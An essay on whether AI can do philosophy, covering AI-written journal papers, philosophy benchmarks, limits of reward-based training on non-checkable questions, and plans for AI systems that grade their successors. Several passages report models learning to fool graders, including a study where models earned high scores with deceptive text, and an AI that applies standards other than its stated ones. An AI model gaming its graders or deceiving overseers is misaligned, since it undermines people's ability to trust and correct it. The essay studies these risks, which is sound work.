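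Philosophers are already using AI in their papers. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran detection software on 11,954 papers published since 2021. The 12 per cent in the title is for 2026, and Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) notes that it depends on the choice of detector and on how many false alarms one tolerates. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, reports that one journal deliberately published a largely AI-written article in August 2026 and that AI-generated submissions have flooded others. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI to drive a significant part of philosophical research, but describes many of the papers that journals receive as of dubious quality.

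These figures measure how much people use AI more than what AI can do. A person may have supplied all the ideas in a published paper that contains AI-written sentences, and a large number of bad submissions shows only that they take little effort to produce.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

AI's scores of 49 out of 50 in physics and 32 per cent in the Counterexample Game have no common unit and come from different generations of models, so they don't show that AI is far worse at philosophy. GPT-5, the best judge of arguments in Cooper's test, was released in August 2025, just after the excitement about the Mathematical Olympiad. Comparing its philosophical judgement with AI's mathematics from late 2026 exaggerates the gap.

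Mathematicians also ignore most failures. OpenAI's model produced a result for only about 9 per cent of the 4,000 problems, but the problems were very hard and a failed attempt uses only computing time. The philosophical tests count every answer. If philosophers could pick out good counterexamples as easily as mathematicians can pick out correct proofs with Lean, a success rate of 32 per cent would be excellent.

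They can't yet do so. In the Counterexample Game, five people each judged the same 60 counterexamples, and 32 per cent of their 300 verdicts were acceptances. Keeping only the counterexamples that Opus accepted would raise that share to just 47 per cent (84 of 180 verdicts). Lean, by contrast, rejects practically every faulty proof.

Lean can do some of this work for philosophy. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that develops philosophical arguments, records their premises and objections to them, and uses Lean to check the arguments it has formalised. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but philosophers mostly dispute the premises. In population ethics, for example, they already know that Arrhenius's five conditions conflict, and they disagree about which to reject.

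Tests that use human ratings as the answer key also penalize a model when it is right and the people are wrong. In physics, GPT-6 Astra could point to a specific error in a human solution, and the researchers could check it. In Cooper's test, a model with better judgement than hers would lose points wherever it disagreed with her. She and her colleagues reduced this problem by discussing their largest disagreements, and she re-examined some of her ratings where the strongest model judges differed from her. Still, such a test becomes less informative as models approach the level of the people who wrote the answer key.

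The way answers are marked can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. MoReBench is a dataset of 1,000 moral cases with marking guides written by people, and leading models did poorly against those guides. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used the same dataset differently and concluded that the models were significantly better at moral reasoning than people had believed. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report test scores as if they were the ability itself. That is risky in mathematics too, but there a model can at least demonstrate its ability by solving an open problem.

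Some philosophers would object to the whole exercise. A post on the blog Leiter Reports (2026) criticises the idea that the main point of philosophical research is to accumulate important truths, no matter how one arrives at them. If the point is mostly to understand a question for oneself, no score for an AI's essays could measure what matters. But that objection doesn't address Wei Dai's worry, because if people have to decide soon which beings have minds that matter, they will need good answers, wherever the answers come from.

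Comparisons within a single study are more informative than comparisons between studies. Extended thinking has helped models a great deal in mathematics and programming, but it barely helped the same kind of models judge conceptual arguments. This is the best evidence in these measurements that progress in the formal sciences doesn't automatically carry over to philosophy. However, it comes from one dataset and from models released in 2025 or earlier. The same dataset shows that stronger models judge better overall, so some progress evidently does carry over.

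The measurements also differ in both field and task. The mathematical results come from solving exact questions, while the philosophical tests involve judging arguments and writing definitions. To find out whether AI is weak at philosophy or weak at judging, researchers would have to test both tasks in both fields. For example, they could ask a model to look for a new impossibility theorem in population ethics and to judge which of two new mathematical definitions will prove more fruitful. If it did well on the theorem and badly on the definitions, its weakness would not be specific to philosophy.

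### Testing for a new formalisation

None of these tests requires a model to find a precise question worth answering, which is the step that took questions out of philosophy. The Counterexample Game comes closest, because the models write definitions. But its instructions forbid switching to a different concept, which several of the historical steps came close to doing. A player who changed what a fair share depends on, as Pascal did, might break the rules.

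Testing today's models on the historical problems would show little, because they were trained on the solutions. A fairer test would use a model trained only on texts from before a certain date. For example, a model trained on texts up to 1935 could be given Hilbert's decision problem to see whether it produces anything like Turing's clerk. For Pascal's problem, the cut-off would have to be 1654. Far less text survives from before then, so a failure might show only that the model had too little training text to reason well about anything.

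Success would be hard to interpret as well. The judges would know the historical answer, so they might read it into a vague response or overlook a good alternative. The question would also give the model a large hint, because asking for an exact definition of "mechanical procedure" suggests that one exists. Turing had much the same hint from Hilbert, though Pascal had to work without one. To account for the hint, researchers could include questions that have never had an agreed answer, such as why pain hurts, and see whether the model proposes definitions for those just as confidently.

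They could also give current models a question that nobody has yet made precise, and see whether specialists adopt the result. Then the model couldn't have read the answer, and the judges wouldn't know it either. But specialists can take a long time to decide, as they did about Cantor's infinite sets.

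## Whether AI will trail in philosophy, and for how long

AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem with a known solution, and two of them are right. A program scores the right answers 1 and the wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the two that scored above the average, and less likely to write answers like the other six. Checking an answer takes very little computation, so the company can repeat this with as many problems as it can collect.

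Suppose a company is training a model to answer whether a billion mediocre lives are better than a million excellent ones. No program can score the answers, because people don't agree on which are right. The company has to ask people how good each answer seems, or use a model that imitates their judgements. Either way, an elegant essay with a hidden mistake may score 0.8, and a clumsy but sound one 0.6. Training then makes the model write more like the elegant essay, including its mistake.

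More training can make this worse. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the remaining errors will mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, but its argument applies to any task that people judge badly. For example, 100 faulty essays might include 80 with an obvious mistake and 20 with a subtle one. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious mistakes and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, they will approve 8 essays with obvious mistakes and 16 with subtle ones. The share of subtle mistakes therefore rises from a fifth of the original errors to two thirds of those rewarded in training.

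Companies can still train models on questions without a checkable answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes consistent gains in medical reasoning and scientific question answering when graders follow a detailed marking guide. It also warns that a grader with nothing to check against can't tell a plausible invented step from a valid one. Whoever writes the marking guide must also know what a good answer contains, and doctors agree on this far more than moral philosophers do.

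### How people check different kinds of research

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, sorts research by how people evaluate it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), describes three groups:

- *Number go up.* A measurement shows whether the work succeeded, as when engineers try to make a model predict text more accurately.
- *Normal science.* Researchers have to judge fuzzier matters, such as how to interpret an experiment, but new data and proofs keep correcting them. Carlsmith includes mathematics here.
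- *Conceptual research.* People can only think about the work and argue about it. His main examples are philosophy, speculation about the future and some political debates.

He expects evaluation to get harder further down this list, and thinks people have a weak record of judging conceptual research. Scientists often judge badly too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists eventually gave it up because of experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity, but moral philosophers who share a mistaken belief can't count on an experiment to expose it.

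Carlsmith groups research by how people check it, not by how much insight it takes. Relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. By the same standard, Turing did conceptual research when he described the clerk and normal science when he proved what no machine can do. Several departures from philosophy therefore include both kinds of work, and the training described above is much better suited to the part that comes after the definition.

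Ethics may be the hardest kind of conceptual research for AI. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), points out that people can at least practise long-range forecasting by making short-range forecasts and checking the results. In ethics, no later event shows whether an answer was right, and even if philosophers come to agree, they could be mistaken.

### Money and attention

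In early 2024, AI image generators often drew hands with four or six fingers. Dai, in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), noticed that AI's difficulty with philosophy had several of the same causes. In both cases, good training material was scarce, much of what existed was unhelpful, and it made up a small share of the total. But developers could expect to fix the hands, because anyone can see at once that a hand is wrong, people understand how hands work, and a company can take more photographs. None of these advantages applies to philosophy. Dai also observed that more people were visibly working on how AI draws hands than on its philosophical reasoning.

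A reader who agreed with Dai said it was hard for others to join in because his problem had no research programme divided into manageable parts and no training scheme for newcomers, while money and status drew promising people towards other work on AI. Dai was still raising the problem in June 2026, when the research group Forethought interviewed him about whether AI's philosophical competence must lag dangerously behind its abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

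AI work on philosophy is no longer so neglected. Clay reports that Pensatura, the system that records and checks philosophical arguments, already uses about 2 billion tokens (word fragments) a day, and he expects hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. He argues that there is demand for such work, since Anthropic studies whether AI systems deserve moral consideration and a British government agency has asked for philosophical advice on AI safety. But he is still looking for funding, so this demand has not yet brought in enough money to pay for the work.

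Commercial incentives may help philosophy indirectly. Companies want AI to design products, plan business strategy and look for cancer treatments, and Carlsmith notes that this work is also hard to evaluate quickly. If companies find better ways to judge it, some of their methods could carry over to philosophy. But a business strategy eventually makes or loses money, so a company could succeed by learning to predict that result without finding a better way to judge an argument about population ethics.

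### Reasons to expect the gap to close

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), he gives about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks AIs will probably at least get closer to those answers than people do, but he doesn't predict when.

One of his reasons is that philosophers mostly don't need laboratories. A chemist with a million AI assistants still has to wait for reactions to finish, but thinking about Newcomb's problem doesn't require an experiment. The history supports him, since Pascal, Cantor and Turing all worked without experiments. His point is less true of consciousness, where researchers needed scanners and patients with electrodes in their brains. A reader of his essay on Forethought's website objected that even beliefs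 nobody can check directly often rest on observation. We think stars continue to exist after they pass out of sight forever because we have a well-tested theory of physics, and the reader believes that moral progress also comes from experience of the world.

Experiments slow scientists down, but they also show them when they are wrong. An AI philosopher would not have to wait for experiments, so it could produce a century's worth of argument in a month, but without experiments to correct it, all of that argument could rest on the same early mistake.

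Bentham's Bulldog also argues from evolution. Evolution favoured general intelligence, not an understanding of Newcomb's problem, and people later used that intelligence to do philosophy. An AI trained on mathematics and programming might similarly acquire philosophical ability as a by-product. He admits this isn't certain, because good reasoning may only make beliefs consistent with one another, and someone who starts from false beliefs can be consistent and still wrong.

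Population ethics shows how serious that doubt is. A perfectly consistent reasoner would see that Arrhenius's five conditions conflict and give one up, but consistency doesn't determine which one. Consistency achieves more in other cases. When Russell found a contradiction in set theory, set theorists had to revise their assumptions, and most of what they believed about sets survived.

Bowkis and colleagues disagree with people who take AI's good prose as evidence that training on checkable tasks improves everything else. Writing has no exact standard, but most readers can tell good writing from bad, so companies can train for it directly with human ratings. Good prose is therefore poor evidence about tasks that people judge badly. The finding that extended thinking barely helped models judge conceptual arguments also suggests that training on checkable tasks doesn't improve everything else,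 though the models tested are now old.

Strohmaier expects progress even if AI does not become more intelligent. Philosophical questions depend heavily on one another, so a claim about what exists may rest on the meaning of a word, a theory of knowledge or physics. No person can follow all these connections, but AI systems could translate thousands of published theories into exact terms and search for counterexamples. He predicts that philosophy will become capital-intensive, with results depending on how much computing people pay for. He thinks formal areas such as decision theory are the most promising. In areas without definite answers, he expects AI to map which combinations of views are coherent.

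This is plausible for exact theories, where a counterexample either works or doesn't. But in the Counterexample Game, definitions of everyday words grew longer with more rounds and hardly improved. Strohmaier also concedes that AI models tend to dwell on minor technical points and struggle to produce original insights, and that no well-documented case exists of an AI solving a philosophical problem. More computing would therefore help most in the parts of philosophy that already resemble mathematics.

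Carlsmith raises a different possibility, that AI will be able to do good philosophy but won't do it. He describes much of philosophy as extending our concepts to unfamiliar cases, as when we ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend them, but we still want it done in a way we would endorse. A very capable AI could know how thoughtful people would extend "cruel" or "honest" but reason differently itself. If so, teaching it philosophy would be more like raising a child in a particular culture than like teaching it physics.

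Carlsmith therefore expects the ability to arrive by default, eventually, and the disposition to be harder to achieve. An exam would show only the ability, so it could miss a lag in the disposition. For example, an AI that writes excellent essays on honesty when asked may apply some other standard when it negotiates on someone's behalf.

### AI systems that grade their successors

If people can't reliably grade philosophy that is better than their own, perhaps AI systems can take over the grading in small steps. Bentham's Bulldog describes such a plan:

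1. Human philosophers grade the work of AI systems for the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions.
2. Developers use the grades to train systems that are somewhat better at philosophy than the graders.
3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. Bentham's Bulldog finds this obvious from experience, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit was doing very good philosophy than to do it at his level. A reader on Forethought's site replied that it was "not at all obvious". The assumption often holds in mathematics, because following a proof is easier than finding one. But judging whether an argument survives every possible objection looks more like judging whether a chess move is the best one. To be sure that it is, a player often has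 to examine the same replies and counter-replies that she would need to find the move herself.

Several of the historical cases support the assumption. Gödel and Church both recognised that Turing's account of "computable" improved on Church's, and Dedekind followed Cantor's proof and simplified it.

Other judges failed to recognise better work. Kronecker, a distinguished mathematician, would have given Cantor's work on infinity the lowest possible grade. The grade for an essay on Allais's lotteries would have depended on whether Savage or Allais marked it. People recognised better work when it started from premises they already accepted or when they could check it as a proof, but they did badly when accepting it meant giving up something that seemed obvious.

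That is a serious problem for a chain of graders. Kronecker could delay Cantor's work, but he couldn't stop younger mathematicians from reading it. Under the plan, work that gets low grades disappears from the next generation's training, and no younger generation with different tastes revives it. Forethought's interview with Adelstein covered a similar worry, that people might select against moral conclusions that seem "weird" and so lock in something mediocre.

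Training against AI graders can also fail in a cruder way, by teaching models to fool the graders. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that small models trained this way could earn very high scores with deceptive text, even from much stronger AI judges. A chain of graders would have to catch this at every step, because a generation of models that passed by fooling its graders would set the standard for the next.

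Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different AIs and trusting them where they agree. Their agreement is stronger evidence the more independent their errors are. If eleven AIs are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time. That falls to 70 per cent if they all make the same mistakes, and they will then be unanimous even when they are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems often share training data and methods, so their errors are likely to be related in ways that are hard to detect.

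The choice of the first graders also matters. A reader of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* pointed out that admirers of Jacques Derrida, a French philosopher famous for his difficult style, tend to regard work in the English-speaking analytic tradition as hardly philosophy, and vice versa. Two chains of graders, one starting from each tradition, could both improve by their own standards without ever coming to agree. Dai agreed that this was a hard part of the problem. He guessed that if nobody understands philosophical reasoning better by the time the first graders have to be chosen, AI developers will choose them according to their own taste.

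The plan might work well for solving precise questions, where good graders can check most of the reasoning. It could also help with definitions like Turing's, which start from shared beliefs. For disputes such as the one between Savage and Allais, it would probably produce increasingly skillful arguments for whichever side the initial graders took.

### Choosing reasoning methods by their record

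The researcher Carl Shulman has a plan that avoids grading philosophical answers. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would train several extremely capable AIs to reason in different ways. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. The developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, then put the philosophical questions to those that did best.

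The idea has a sensible basis. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Shulman argued that progress is possible even in fields without a consensus, because some people are measurably better than others at forecasting and similar tasks. Anyone wanting advice on a hard question would rather get it from someone who is usually right about other things.

The history supports this up to a point. Pascal, Fermat, Cantor and Turing were all excellent at questions with checkable answers, and they also found the decisive definitions or ways of looking at the problem. But von Neumann's record was at least as good, and he had no idea how to begin on Hilbert's decision problem. Kronecker was an outstanding mathematician too. Besides, these questions all turned out to have mathematical answers, so it is no surprise that mathematicians found them.

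The historical record is even less informative about the questions that stayed in dispute, such as what a probability is or whether the continuum hypothesis has an answer. People with equally good track records hold opposite views on these questions, so comparing track records can't show which view to trust, and the same would be true of AIs.

A method of reasoning could be excellent on every question people can check and eccentric on all the others. It would get the same score as a method that is excellent on both, as in Goodman's puzzle about "grue", where every green emerald examined so far is also grue. An AI product could reason this way and still pass every test in the plan. Shulman himself told 80,000 Hours that people might want AI products that protect their religious or political beliefs, and that these would have to reason about sensitive topics differently from how they reason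 about whether code will run.

In reply to a reader on Forethought's site, Bentham's Bulldog agreed that developers should also test the AIs on questions whose answers can't be checked but that people feel confident about. For instance, they could reject any method that approves of torture for fun. The reader wanted to go further and ask whether each AI's principles of reasoning are plausible in themselves. Both additions would catch the worst eccentricities, but they would also bring back the human philosophical judgement that the plan was meant to do without.

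Developers could test the assumption directly on old disputes. Carlsmith suggests that if people can evaluate physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, they can train a model on the easiest level and test it on the next, as evidence about how it would do on the hardest. Questions that have left philosophy could serve as the middle level. For example, developers could choose reasoning methods by their success on mathematics known before 1936, then check whether the best methods support Turing's definition of computability over one based on the primitive recursive functions. Success would be encouraging, but people have managed to settle these questions, so it would be weaker evidence about the ones they still can't settle.

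### Three forecasts

Finding a precise question, answering it and judging whether the answer covers the original question could each become easy for AI at a different time, which gives three forecasts. These compare AI's ability in philosophy with its ability in science and mathematics, not with human ability in philosophy, so an AI could surpass every living philosopher and still be much worse at philosophy than at mathematics.

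If all three tasks depend on one general ability, as Williamson's account of philosophical method suggests, AI will improve at philosophy about as fast as at other theoretical subjects. Independent discoveries, such as Post's and Turing's, fit this forecast. The weak results so far would then be due to old models and the small effort companies have put into philosophy.

AI may lag only in finding precise questions, because training rewards a model for answering the question it was given and seldom for replacing it with a better one. This lag would probably be short. People accepted Cantor's definition largely because it led to so many results, which took mathematicians decades to work out. An AI that proves theorems in hours could propose a thousand definitions, work out the consequences of each, and keep the most fruitful. People would still have to decide what counts as fruitful, since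 it is easy to generate endless dull theorems, but they would at least have results to judge by.

*A lasting lag in judging what remains.* For some questions, working out an answer's consequences doesn't settle whether it is the answer people wanted. People who refuse to rank populations by total welfare, for example, know the consequences of doing so very well. The only available standard is human judgement, which is divided. An AI trained on that judgement would learn the division too, and the lag would last until people found shared starting points or another way to tell who is right.

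These observations, over roughly the next five years, would help to decide between the forecasts:

| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No lag | Specialists adopt an AI's definition for a question that people had argued about informally. Models improve at judging arguments as fast as they improve at mathematics. | Models go on solving famous mathematical problems while their judgement of arguments hardly changes. |
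| A lag only in finding precise questions | AI proves important theorems in decision theory or population ethics, but people still supply nearly all the axioms and definitions. | AI regularly supplies good definitions itself, or people supply them and specialists still can't agree whether the resulting answers matter. |
| A lasting lag in judging what remains | Models give different answers about Newcomb's problem or population ethics depending on who graded them in training. | Separately trained models arrive at a view that their graders rejected, and their arguments win over philosophers who had opposed it. |

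Agreement between models would not be enough to refute the last forecast, because the models may have learned the same opinion from the same texts. Agreement on an unpopular view would be much stronger evidence. Cantor's view of infinity would have qualified in his time, since Kronecker and other mathematicians rejected it.

Different forecasts could be right for different questions. In decision theory and other formal areas, the history suggests that AI will lag only briefly, if at all, because people already know how to state the problems and check the proofs. The history gives much less reason to expect AI to settle why pain hurts, or which of Arrhenius's conditions to give up. These questions are closer to the ones that worry Dai.

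Even a modest difference in speed could matter. Suppose that in ten years AI does a century's worth of science and half a century's worth of philosophy. Philosophy would be advancing five times faster than before, but would end the decade fifty years behind science.

### Past delays and human acceptance

How long a lag would last is harder to forecast than where it would appear. *Wei Dai's Shortform* estimates that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, judging by comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. But past delays in philosophy and mathematics came largely from how people lived and worked. Mathematicians took 160 years to get from Pacioli's rule to Pascal's, and for most of that time probably nobody was working on the problem. Letters took days to arrive, an editor could hold up a paper, and people had other work to do. An AI system could do the same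 amount of thinking in very little time.

We can therefore learn almost nothing from these delays about how fast AI could think of a solution, but we can learn more about what holds people up after somebody has found one. Cantor waited longer for acceptance than Turing because he asked people to give up more, and faster computers don't change that. If the obstacle is that people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, AIs could repeat several decades of human disagreement in several months without getting any closer to settling it.

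Slow human acceptance could therefore cause a further delay, even if AI philosophy were excellent. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that people will need ways to verify and test AI advice before they can rely on it. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, OpenAI, has good reason to be suspicious of an answer that favours the company. One reader on Forethought's site predicted that an AI far smarter than any human will deny that there are objective moral truths, and that philosophers who believe in them will refuse to accept its conclusion. Without a way to check the AI's argument, an outsider couldn't tell whether those philosophers were being stubborn or were right to refuse.

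People could also accept AI's answers too soon. In the discussion of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai wrote that almost nobody then trusted AI to do philosophy because it was so plainly bad at it. If AI came to seem much better at philosophy than it was, many people would trust it, and they could be hard to dissuade. A long delay in acceptance would at least leave time to find mistakes.

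Dai's comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes the most dangerous case, in which AI surpasses people in most areas but remains behind or distorted in philosophy. He thinks it would seem too late to stop by then. He later saw one narrow way out, if the AI systems themselves realised that they were bad at philosophy and understood why that matters. That would require them to judge their own philosophical work correctly, the ability they would be most likely to lack.
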